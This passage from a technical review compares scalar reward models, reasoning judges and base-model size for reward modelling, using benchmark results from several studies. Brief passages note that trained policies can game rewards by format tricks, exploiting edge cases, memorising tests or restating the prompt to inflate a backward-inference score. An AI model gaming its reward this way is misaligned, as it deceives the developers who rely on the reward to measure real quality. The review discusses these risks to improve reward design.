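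The final 8B model gained almost 3 points when it also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels reversed. A large share of the discarded labels must have been wrong in a consistent way, because reversing random labels would have taught the model nothing. The team did not check this pool thoroughly, so some of the reversed labels are probably wrong too.

Relatively few pairs were enough once they were good. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, outperformed the earlier 70B model. But producing those pairs required the whole pipeline, so a developer couldn't get the same result by labelling just any 290,000 pairs.

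Filtering does not solve the problem of conflicting preferences. In early experiments, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led the reward model to pick up accidental cues such as formatting. The team mostly avoided this by prioritizing objective and uncontroversial pairs, at the risk of leaving out minority preferences.

### Scalar reward models in 2026

*Open Rubric System*, from February 2026, still describes scalar reward models as the standard source of reward in training on human feedback. In June, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of reward model on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, by then almost a year old, averaged 85.6, the highest of the three scalar models they listed, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B averaged 74.0.

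Some systems that now beat it on RewardBench 2 work differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, reports a higher overall score from a system that combines a language model's rubric scores, an overall grade and code that checks explicit constraints. Companies may have better scalar models that they haven't released, since they rarely publish the reward models they use.

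### The reply from the side of scale

People who favour scale can point out that very large models did much of Skywork's labelling. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. In that case, a small reward model partly copies the judgments of much larger ones, and better base models would improve it by improving its labels.

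Liu and colleagues tested the judges as a group, and the results partly support this. The group averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8B model's 85.8. The judges were better at correctness, scoring 89.6 on PPE correctness and 87.8 on JudgeBench, against 83.4 and 80.0 for the 8B model, but they scored lower on the other five benchmarks. The version with reversed pairs had a higher average than the group, at 88.6, but did not beat it on PPE correctness or JudgeBench.

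The human labels must have added something, because a model that only copied the judges would be unlikely to outperform them on so many tests, and the same kind of judges produced much worse training data without human guidance. Still, a team with only small judges would probably have produced worse labels, especially in maths and code.

Scale also helps within the series. On the same training data, the average of the Qwen3 versions rises by 8.4 points from 0.6B to 8B parameters. The gains shrink as the models get larger, from 4.3 points between 0.6B and 1.7B to 2.6 between 1.7B and 4B and 1.5 between 4B and 8B. Among the Llama versions, the gains grow from 4.8 points between 1B and 3B to 8.7 between 3B and 8B.

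Size can't fully explain that last jump, because Qwen3 8B has as many parameters as the Llama model and the same training data but scores 6.5 points lower. Among the other base models of similar size that the team tried, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 75.4 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 82.8. The choice of base model can therefore change the result by 10 points with hardly any change in size. This supports a broader version of the scale view, in which better base models matter more than bigger ones. Newer base models aren't reliably better, though, since the Llama model is older than the Qwen3 model it beats.

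Larger models did better even on human votes, where WorldPM had found 7B and 72B models about equal. The scores of Skywork's Qwen3 models on PPE's votes rose steadily from 65.3 at 0.6B to 70.6 at 8B. Poor labels may have hidden the benefit of size in WorldPM's experiment, and if so, better data would make larger models more worthwhile. The comparison is rough, though, because the Skywork models are much smaller than WorldPM's largest.

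Liu and colleagues expected 70B base models to do better still, but ruled them out because of the cost of training and using them. Their results show that an 8B model with excellent data can beat a 70B model with ordinary data, but not how much a 70B model would gain from the same 26 million pairs.

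## The case for judges that reason before scoring

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge can use more computation on hard cases. It can solve a maths problem itself before comparing two solutions, write down what a good answer would need, or judge the same answers several times and combine the results. Proponents argue that more computation at scoring time can make up for fewer parameters, so a mid-sized base model that reasons at length could judge as well as a much larger one that doesn't.

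### From prompt to verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for its judges, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Under this prompt, the judge classifies each request as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning request, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, justifies the weights, and compares the answers on each criterion, quoting or paraphrasing them as evidence. In both cases, it ends by naming the better answer, "A" or "B".

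In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B explains seven. The trained judge gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It correctly chose B, partly because A lists skin lesions and vision loss, which the judge considered untypical. A scalar score would not have included an explanation. But this explanation is partly wrong, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

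### Training on the verdict

Training can improve a judge beyond what prompting alone achieves. Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct scored 85.8 on RewardBench as an untrained judge and 91.4 after Chen and colleagues trained it in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgements by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given the correct label and wrote out reasons for it. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the judge wrote several judgements of each preference pair, and each judgement received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. GRPO then reinforced the higher-reward judgements, including their reasoning.

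Suppose a judge makes four judgements on a pair and gets three right, with a reward of +1 for each right judgement and −1 for the wrong one. The rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so each right judgement gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, they all get zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, which is a good reason to filter out easy pairs.

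To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B model on the same data to give its verdict immediately. That version averaged 77.4 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while the reasoning version averaged 81.2. Knowledge learned from o3 and Claude explains little of the gap, since a model that first imitated their judgements and then learned to answer immediately averaged 77.8.

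Reinforcement learning can also improve a judge much more than imitation does. Raychev and colleagues compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories. Before training, it agreed with a larger judge's labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating a 32B model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 83.2%. In the same experiments, however, policies trained with reasoning judges were often worse than those trained with answer-only judges.

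In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 preference pairs without human labels, using 17,000 real user prompts and 5,000 maths problems. The rejected answer is a response to an altered version of the user prompt or, for a maths problem, a solution with the wrong result. The table shows Llama models before and after training on these pairs, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for comparison. On JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the better answer in both answer orders to be scored as correct.

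| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | PPE votes | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 32.3 |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 85.4 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 48.6 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 66.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 90.6 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 |

The trained 8B judge matched or beat the untrained 70B judge on RewardBench and RM-Bench, so training made up for a ninefold difference in size on those two benchmarks. The 8B judge was still five to seven points behind on the other three. Training also barely helped the 70B judge predict human votes.

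A judge that reasons badly still picks the better of two options about half the time, and training that rewards only the verdict then reinforces the bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that developers should not expect correct verdicts to teach sound critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore also trains judges on critiques written by people, and reports both better critiques and more accurate verdicts.

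### DeepSeek-GRM

The Chinese company DeepSeek directly tested whether extra computation can replace a larger model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM-27B on Google's Gemma 2 27B. This judge writes principles, or criteria, tailored to each request. It then writes a critique of the answers using them and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list.

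A small experiment suggested that it was worth training a judge to write principles. An untrained Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% when it used GPT-4o principles selected because they had led to correct scores. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the selected ones. The selection relied on the correct labels, which a judge doesn't have in real use, so the judge had to learn to write good principles itself.

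Training again had two stages:

1. The model learned the format from 186,000 example judgements, mixed with about a million general instruction examples. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the judgements, and the team discarded those that favoured the wrong answer, along with requests on which every attempt succeeded. For some examples, the team told the model which answer was best. It then sometimes skipped the real analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.
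2. Reinforcement learning used another 237,000 examples. When there were several answers, a judgement earned +1 only if the best answer scored strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. A fairly strong KL penalty was necessary, because with a weak one the judge collapsed on some kinds of request.

The judge votes by scoring the answers several times, in shuffled order and with new principles each time, and the system adds up the scores. Suppose answer A gets 7, 8, 6 and 8, and answer B gets 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first judgement is a tie, but the totals are 29 and 27. Summing gives finer scores and averages out some mistakes.

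Some judgements are poor, so Liu and colleagues also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a judgement is correct. The system keeps the half of the judgements with the highest predictions and adds up only their scores. The averages below cover RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| One judgement, sampled at random | 67.9 |
| One judgement, taking the most likely token at each step | 69.9 |
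| 8 votes | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 71.0 |
| 8 votes, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.0 |
| 32 votes, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8 |
| Scalar reward model, same base model and compatible data | 68.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 filtered votes score 4.9 points higher than one randomly sampled judgement. Compared with the better way of getting a single judgement, the gain is 2.9 points, or 1.1 without the meta reward model that filters the votes. Most of the gain comes from the first eight votes.

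J1's gains from voting were similarly small. With 32 votes, the 70B judge's overall PPE accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.4%. If each verdict had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of 32 would be right about 99% of the time. The judge must therefore repeat mostly the same mistakes, which more votes can't fix.

The comparison with the scalar model favours reasoning less than the averages suggest. A single DeepSeek-GRM judgement was more accurate than the scalar model on RewardBench (86.0 against 81.7) and RMB (69.0 against 57.9), but less accurate on PPE correctness (59.8 against 66.7) and human votes (64.7 against 68.3). Liu and colleagues think the judge needs stronger reasoning to check answers on verifiable tasks. J1 70B's score of 72.9 on PPE correctness fits that explanation, though its larger and newer base model could also explain the score.

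### More samples or a larger model

Liu and colleagues also trained judges from larger DeepSeek models and tested them on RewardBench. The 27B judge with 32 votes did about as well as the 671B judge with one. When the meta reward model was added, the 27B judge needed only eight votes to get the best result overall. This is the main evidence that more computation at scoring time can replace parameters.

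But the smaller judge takes more computation to run in this comparison. The 671B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the judgements are about equally long, eight by the 27B model take roughly six times as much computation as one by the 671B model, and 32 take about 23 times as much. The 27B model does need far less memory, and a developer can run its judgements in parallel to keep the delay short.

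Longer reasoning isn't always better either. On a sample of 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236B judge that had only been fine-tuned, although R1 reasons at much greater length. Whitehouse and colleagues later reported 90.6 for R1 on the full benchmark, so the prompt or the small sample may explain the poor result. More reasoning did help a 14B judge that Chen and colleagues had trained for it. Its average score improved as they raised the token limit from 512 to 8,192 in both training and testing.

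### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. On JudgeBench, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% in the other. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 37% of pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried two ways of training the judge to keep its verdict when the two responses swap places. Showing it every pair in both orders lowered the share of changed verdicts to 28%, and rewarding it only when it was right in both orders lowered the share to 26%. The 70B judge, trained on both orders, still changed its verdict on 21% of pairs.

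GRPO can cancel the effect of such rewards. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts on a pair if the judge was usually right in both orders. This doubled every reward in a group, and GRPO then removed the effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Another remedy is to score each answer separately, so that order cannot affect the result. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. On PPE correctness, the 8B version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. The best 8B judge that compared answers directly was right in both orders on only 43.9%. Much of this gap arises because the comparing judge gets no credit for pairs it judges correctly in only one order. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 58.3%, and the separate scores would be right on 58.5% of pairs if a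 coin flip settled each tie. Separate scoring removes the inconsistency without making the judge noticeably more accurate on this benchmark.

### Small judges and backward inference

Very small models are often poor judges, however they are prompted. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, suggest giving them an easier task. Their method, FLIP, shows the model only the answer and asks which instruction would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one, measured by the F1 score:

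F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the inferred prompt that also appear in the real one, and recall is the share of words in the real prompt that also appear in the inferred one. Suppose the real prompt is "What animal symbolizes the United States?" and the answer is about pandas. The model might infer "What animal symbolizes China?" The two prompts share three words, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and F1 is 0.6. A good answer about the bald eagle could lead the model to infer the exact prompt, for an F1 of 1.

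Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on four domains of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%.

| Method | Focus | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each answer | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Rank all four answers | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| Compare pairs | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

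Wang and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 79.6%, but the ordinary judges were mostly below chance. Some of these low scores probably reflect missing verdicts. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored only 3.2% in Math when ranking four answers, perhaps because the 512-token limit cut off its reasoning.

Nearly all of FLIP's advantage over guessing is in Focus, which suits the method because the wrong answers there are responses to altered prompts, and FLIP works by inferring the prompt. With FLIP, Qwen3 8B scored 72.2 in Focus, close to the 73.4 that GPT-4.1 gets as an ordinary judge. GPT-4.1 gained only 1.6 points from the method. A well-chosen judging task can therefore make up for a model's smaller size on this kind of error, but FLIP did little for factual accuracy or maths.

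FLIP also worked as a training reward. A 7B policy averaged 62.3 over five benchmarks before GRPO, 63.5 after training with ratings from Qwen3 1.7B, and 64.6 after training with FLIP using the same model. FLIP can't score one-word answers, which fit too many prompts, or reward refusals without some change to the method. A policy could also learn to inflate its score by restating the prompt in its answer. When Wang and colleagues inserted paraphrased prompts into wrong answers, FLIP lost accuracy but still did better than the ordinary judges.

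### Written criteria and program checks

Rubric grading splits a judgement into smaller questions. In a simple version, the score is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets. With the weights from the sickle-cell example, an answer that is accurate and clear but meets neither of the other criteria scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The judge can write the rubric, as in RM-R1, or experts can. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses an expert rubric to train a model that rewrites questions for a search system. Before training, the developers check the rubric scores against separate human labels. The final reward combines the rubric score with a measure of what the search retrieves. The rubric helps because, without it, 18% of the groups of answers earned no reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups.

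Rubrics can add information even where tests exist. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to select training data for software agents. The selected data encouraged good working habits and improved results on held-out tasks, and the judge did not need to be expert-level. Writing the rubrics was still largely manual.

Developers may not need a reward model when a program can check the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a typical reward as the sum of a term for the required format and a term for the correct final answer. For code, the reward can be the share of tests passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1 with showing how effective such rewards can be. These rewards have no learned parameters, so a larger base model can't improve them.

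Programs have limits too, since they can't easily check a proof or recognise every correct way of writing a formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that policies can still use format tricks, exploit edge cases or memorise the tests. Success on checkable tasks may also not carry over to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared eight ways of training Qwen3 4B with verifiers, a reward model or both, and found that gains on checkable and open-ended tasks behaved very differently.

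### What developers use now

According to recent reports, developers of open models use a mixture of rewards. They score tasks with programs where they can, and differ mainly in how they score the rest.

- Qwen: *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rules for checkable requirements, a 72-billion-parameter judge that compares answers with a reference, and a scalar reward model for tasks without a reference.
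- GLM: *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, trained outcome reward models and generative judges.
- NVIDIA: *Nemotron 3 Nano* used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as its judge, and the judge's scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds a bonus for short answers, but only if they are also good. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on checkable tasks first, then on longer software tasks, and uses human-preference training last.
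- DeepSeek: the developers of *DeepSeek-V4*, whose policy acts as its own judge, say that this design needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all its post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and environments with checkable results, since the algorithms stayed the same.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek have therefore moved from scalar reward models to judges, choosing large judges over small ones that reason for longer. NVIDIA's judge has almost eight times as many parameters as the 30-billion-parameter policy it helped train, and DeepSeek's judge is as large as the policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their rewards, so their practice could differ.

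### The cost of reasoning

Comparing answers in pairs can require a reasoning judge to generate a lot of text. With 16 answers to a prompt, there are 120 pairs. J1's reasoning settles at about 500 tokens per comparison, so judging every pair once would take about 60,000 tokens, and checking both orders would double that. A scalar reward model scores each of the 16 answers once, without generating any text.

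Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation makes judges hard to use in large-scale reinforcement learning. One response is to reason only when necessary. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts a fast scoring mode and a slow reasoning mode in the same model, so the slow mode can reuse the earlier processing of the prompt and answers. Other systems send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, up to a fixed budget.

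### Dependence on data and the base model

RM-R1 shows how much a reasoning judge still depends on its base model. The table compares RM-R1 with two earlier reward models and with second-generation Skywork scalar models, also from 2025.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 on Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
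| RM-R1 on Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 91.9 |

The 32B RM-R1 judge beat a scalar model more than twice its size, which seemed to suggest that reasoning matters more than parameter count. But both 8B Skywork models beat the 32B judge by several points without any reasoning. In its own tests, the Skywork team measured INF-ORM at 75.4 on RM-Bench instead of 70.9, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little, though the Llama version's 10-point lead over the judge is too large for differences in testing to explain. RM-R1 learned from fewer than 100,000 preference pairs, most of them from the first Skywork dataset,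 while Skywork-Reward-V2 had a far larger curated set.

Reasoning also seems to work better in larger models. RM-R1's average score rose by more than seven points from 7B to 32B parameters, and Chen and colleagues found that the relative gain from their training grew with size. They fitted a straight line to only three sizes, all from one model family, so the trend could easily change outside that range. If it holds, developers who add reasoning will gain more from a larger base model, whereas one would expect them to gain less if reasoning simply replaced parameters.

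## How much a larger base model adds when the data are held fixed

A leaderboard can't show what a larger base model adds, because its entries differ in data and training recipe as well as size. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, four reward models built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B score from 72.8 to 84.1.

Leaderboards also cover few base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Measuring the effect of the base model requires training many reward models on the same pairs and changing only the base model.

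### Ai2's controlled runs

Malik and colleagues compared base models on fixed data using 120 scalar reward models, all trained with the same code and the Bradley–Terry loss. They used the Tulu mixture (270,000 preference pairs) and the first Skywork dataset (80,000), separately and together. They also varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The table gives the RewardBench 2 score of the best run for each combination. "SFT", "DPO" and "RL" are successive stages of Tulu 3, Ai2's own post-training of Llama 3.1.

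| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (pretrained-only) | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (pretrained-only) | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
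| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

With both datasets, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu SFT. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the pretrained-only model adds 7.9 points, and the same change adds 5.1 for Qwen. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs adds between 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 9.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

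So a ninefold increase in size added about as much as the smallest of these other gains. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct even outperformed the one built on Tulu 3 70B SFT, which was trained on the same pairs and has about ten times as many parameters.

Meta's post-training produced the 7.9 points without adding parameters, so whether they count for or against scale depends on whether "scaling" includes post-training.

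For all five post-trained 7B and 8B models, training on the 80,000 Skywork pairs alone gave better results than training on the 270,000 Tulu pairs, so the gain from the Skywork pairs comes more from their content than from their number. Some of this advantage may be specific to the RewardBench family of tests.

Adding the Skywork pairs raised the score of Tulu 3 70B SFT by 6.0 points and that of Tulu 3 8B SFT by 4.7. This is a single comparison, but it goes against one of the main predictions of the scale view, that the choice of data matters less for larger base models. The 8B model trained on both datasets also beat the 70B model trained on the Tulu pairs alone by two points.

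### The gains by domain

Results differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many points each change of base model added or removed when both datasets were used.

| Domain | Llama Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tulu SFT, 8B to 70B | Llama 8B, pretrained-only to Instruct | Qwen 7B, pretrained-only to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +7.0 | +7.5 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
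| Math | +8.2 | +9.9 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Ties | +11.9 | +22.5 | +22.3 | +16.5 |
| Precise IF | −2.5 | −1.9 | +8.2 | +8.2 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 | +6.9 | −3.3 |
| Focus | −4.2 | −11.1 | +7.5 | +0.6 |

The larger models did better in Factuality and Math, where a reward model has to know the facts or follow the calculation. This is consistent with the case for scale and with WorldPM's results on objective tests. But a small model from a different family can still match a large one. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in Math, higher than either 70B model, and Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's Instruct models are themselves strong at maths.

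Most of the average gain from size comes from Ties, which has only 102 of the 1,865 prompts. Across the other five domains, going from 8B to 70B raises the average score by 1.5 points for Llama and 0.3 for Tulu. A smaller model can also do well in Ties, as Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct went from 62.4 with the Tulu pairs to 87.6 with both datasets, close to the 70B Llama model's 88.3.

The small drops in Precise IF and Safety are weak evidence that larger models are worse there, since the 2.5-point drop in Precise IF is four prompts out of 160. But the Precise IF scores suggest that nine times the parameters brought no improvement, and both models still get more than half of the items wrong. Better data can change that. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 45.6 in Precise IF with a 3B Llama model and 66.3 with an 8B one.

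The drop in Focus is harder to dismiss, particularly the 11 points for Tulu. The 70B Tulu model also scored lower in Focus than the smaller one when both were trained on the Tulu pairs alone (63.2 against 71.3). The reason is unclear. A larger model should be at least as good as a small one at detecting that an answer addresses the wrong question, so the training settings are one possible cause.

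### How much tuning could have hidden

Ai2 tried many settings on its 8B models, mostly on Tulu 3 8B SFT, and then ran only the best combinations on its 70B models. This could put the 70B models at a disadvantage. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate, so the best setting at 8B may not be the best at 70B. The best score from many runs is also partly luck, which favours the models with more runs.

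The 8B experiments show how much the settings matter. These are the average scores of Tulu 3 8B SFT on the Tulu pairs:

| Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

With two passes over the data, the lowest learning rate scores 3.4 points below the middle one, about as much as the 3.3-point gain from 8B to 70B Llama. The 70B model could have lost that much to poor settings. The real gain would then be six or seven points, still less than the gain from replacing the pretrained-only 8B model with the Instruct version.

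A second pass improved scores at the two lower rates but reduced them at the highest, where each further pass reduced them again. It also helped slightly with the Skywork pairs (from 65.6 to 66.7) and with Qwen on the Tulu pairs (from 63.4 to 63.7). A third pass was never meaningfully better than two, so Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later runs. Eight of their 18 best models were trained with two passes.

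### Forty base models up to 10 billion parameters

Ahrabian and colleagues avoided the tuning problem by trying ten learning rates on every model. They compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, training each in two ways, by regression on HelpSteer2's ratings and with the Bradley–Terry loss on direct comparisons of the same answers. They tested the results on the original RewardBench.

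Their headline result is that replacing the Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size improves the score by 3 to 14%, which their full results suggest are percentage points. The largest gain is for Gemma 2 2B over Llama 3.2 1B with Bradley–Terry training, a comparison that slightly favors Gemma because it has twice as many parameters. With 3 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 beats Llama 3.2 by 13.6 points with Bradley–Terry training but only 3.1 with ratings.

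The results from training on ratings are more reliable here, because Bradley–Terry training was unstable on such a small dataset. Falcon3 10B, for example, scored 85.9 when trained on ratings and 57.7, barely above chance, when trained on pairs. The table shows some of the ratings results.

| Model family | 0.5B | 1–2B | 3–4B | 7–8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
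| Qwen 2 | 61.9 | 72.9 | – | 81.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | – | 67.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Falcon3 | – | 53.9 | 75.2 | 82.7 |

Within each family, larger models scored higher in almost every case, and the gains were much bigger than those Ai2 found between 8B and 70B. The table is also good evidence that newer base models are better at a given size. Alibaba released the three Qwen generations between January and September 2024 and raised the pretraining data for the 7B model from 4 to 7 to 18 trillion tokens. With the same preference data, the reward model built on the 7B model gained almost 6 points with each new generation. A 1.5B model from the last generation scored higher than the 7B model from January.

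This is the strongest support for the scale view in any of the controlled comparisons, provided that "scale" includes better pretraining and post-training. But the newer Qwen models were no better than the older ones at 0.5B, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2, compared with 84.3 for the older Llama 3 8B Instruct.

A model's scores on common benchmarks also help predict how good a reward model it will make. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward-model scores with 33 such benchmarks and found correlations of 0.8 or more for several, but no single benchmark was good at identifying the top few models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better, which suggests that parameter count adds some information that test scores don't provide.

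### Which stage of post-training helps

Ahrabian and colleagues also trained reward models on the same ratings, starting from checkpoints at different stages of Llama 3.1 8B's post-training. The model that started from the pretrained-only checkpoint scored 72.9 and the one from Tulu 3 SFT scored 84.2, a relative gain of 15.5% that came mostly from Safety and Chat Hard. The score fell to 81.6 with the DPO checkpoint and 80.2 with the final one, 3% and 5% below SFT. Almost half of the drop was in Reasoning.

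Ai2's results for the same three models were nearly equal, at 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 with both datasets. One possible explanation is that reward training can make up for small differences between starting points with 350,000 pairs, but not with HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so prompts. Ai2's runs on a single dataset are consistent with this, since the later stages scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than SFT. But the two teams also used different benchmarks and training objectives, so this explanation is only a guess.

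In both sets of results, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings a clear improvement, and Ai2's later stages add little or nothing for reward modelling. Tulu 3 SFT was a better starting point than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by one point on HelpSteer2's ratings, but worse by 4.6 points in Ai2's runs. A developer choosing between two good base models therefore has to test them on the data that the reward model will use.

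### Series that go beyond 10 billion parameters

In the original RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues tested two older series of DPO models as implicit reward models. The score of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, rose from 71.7 at 7B to 73.4 at 13B and 76.1 at 70B. Safety improved most, with the 70B model scoring almost 11 points higher than the 7B one. Qwen 1.5 showed no such trend, scoring 68.7 at 7B, 69.8 at 14B and 68.2 at 72B. Its largest model was better at Chat but worse at Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to trouble generalising to text unlike the training data.

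These series suggest that returns diminish around 8 billion parameters. Between 3B and 7B or 8B, the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon models in the 40-model study gained roughly 4 to 6 points per doubling of parameters. From there to 70B, Ai2's models gained a little over one point per doubling on RewardBench 2, and Tulu 2 gained about the same on RewardBench. The benchmarks and data differ, so the exact rates aren't comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

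A more recent series of reward models seems at first to contradict this. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained them from six sizes of Qwen3 on 90% of the Skywork pairs and tested them on the remaining 10%. The table shows results for the models trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

| Base model | Held-out Skywork pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 22.4 |
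| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.6 | 67.3 |

On RewardBench 2, the score rises by 25 points between 8B and 14B, and the smallest model scores worse than random guessing. These differences cannot be attributed to size alone.

Nikulkov used the same learning rate for every model size. Three other methods of training the small models on the same pairs gave better results. One of them, which also pushes scores partway through an answer closer to later ones, raised the 1.7B model from 28.7 to 44.5. At 14B, none of the three improved the score by more than half a point. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3 with the standard loss, compared with 47.4 for the Qwen3 model of the same size.

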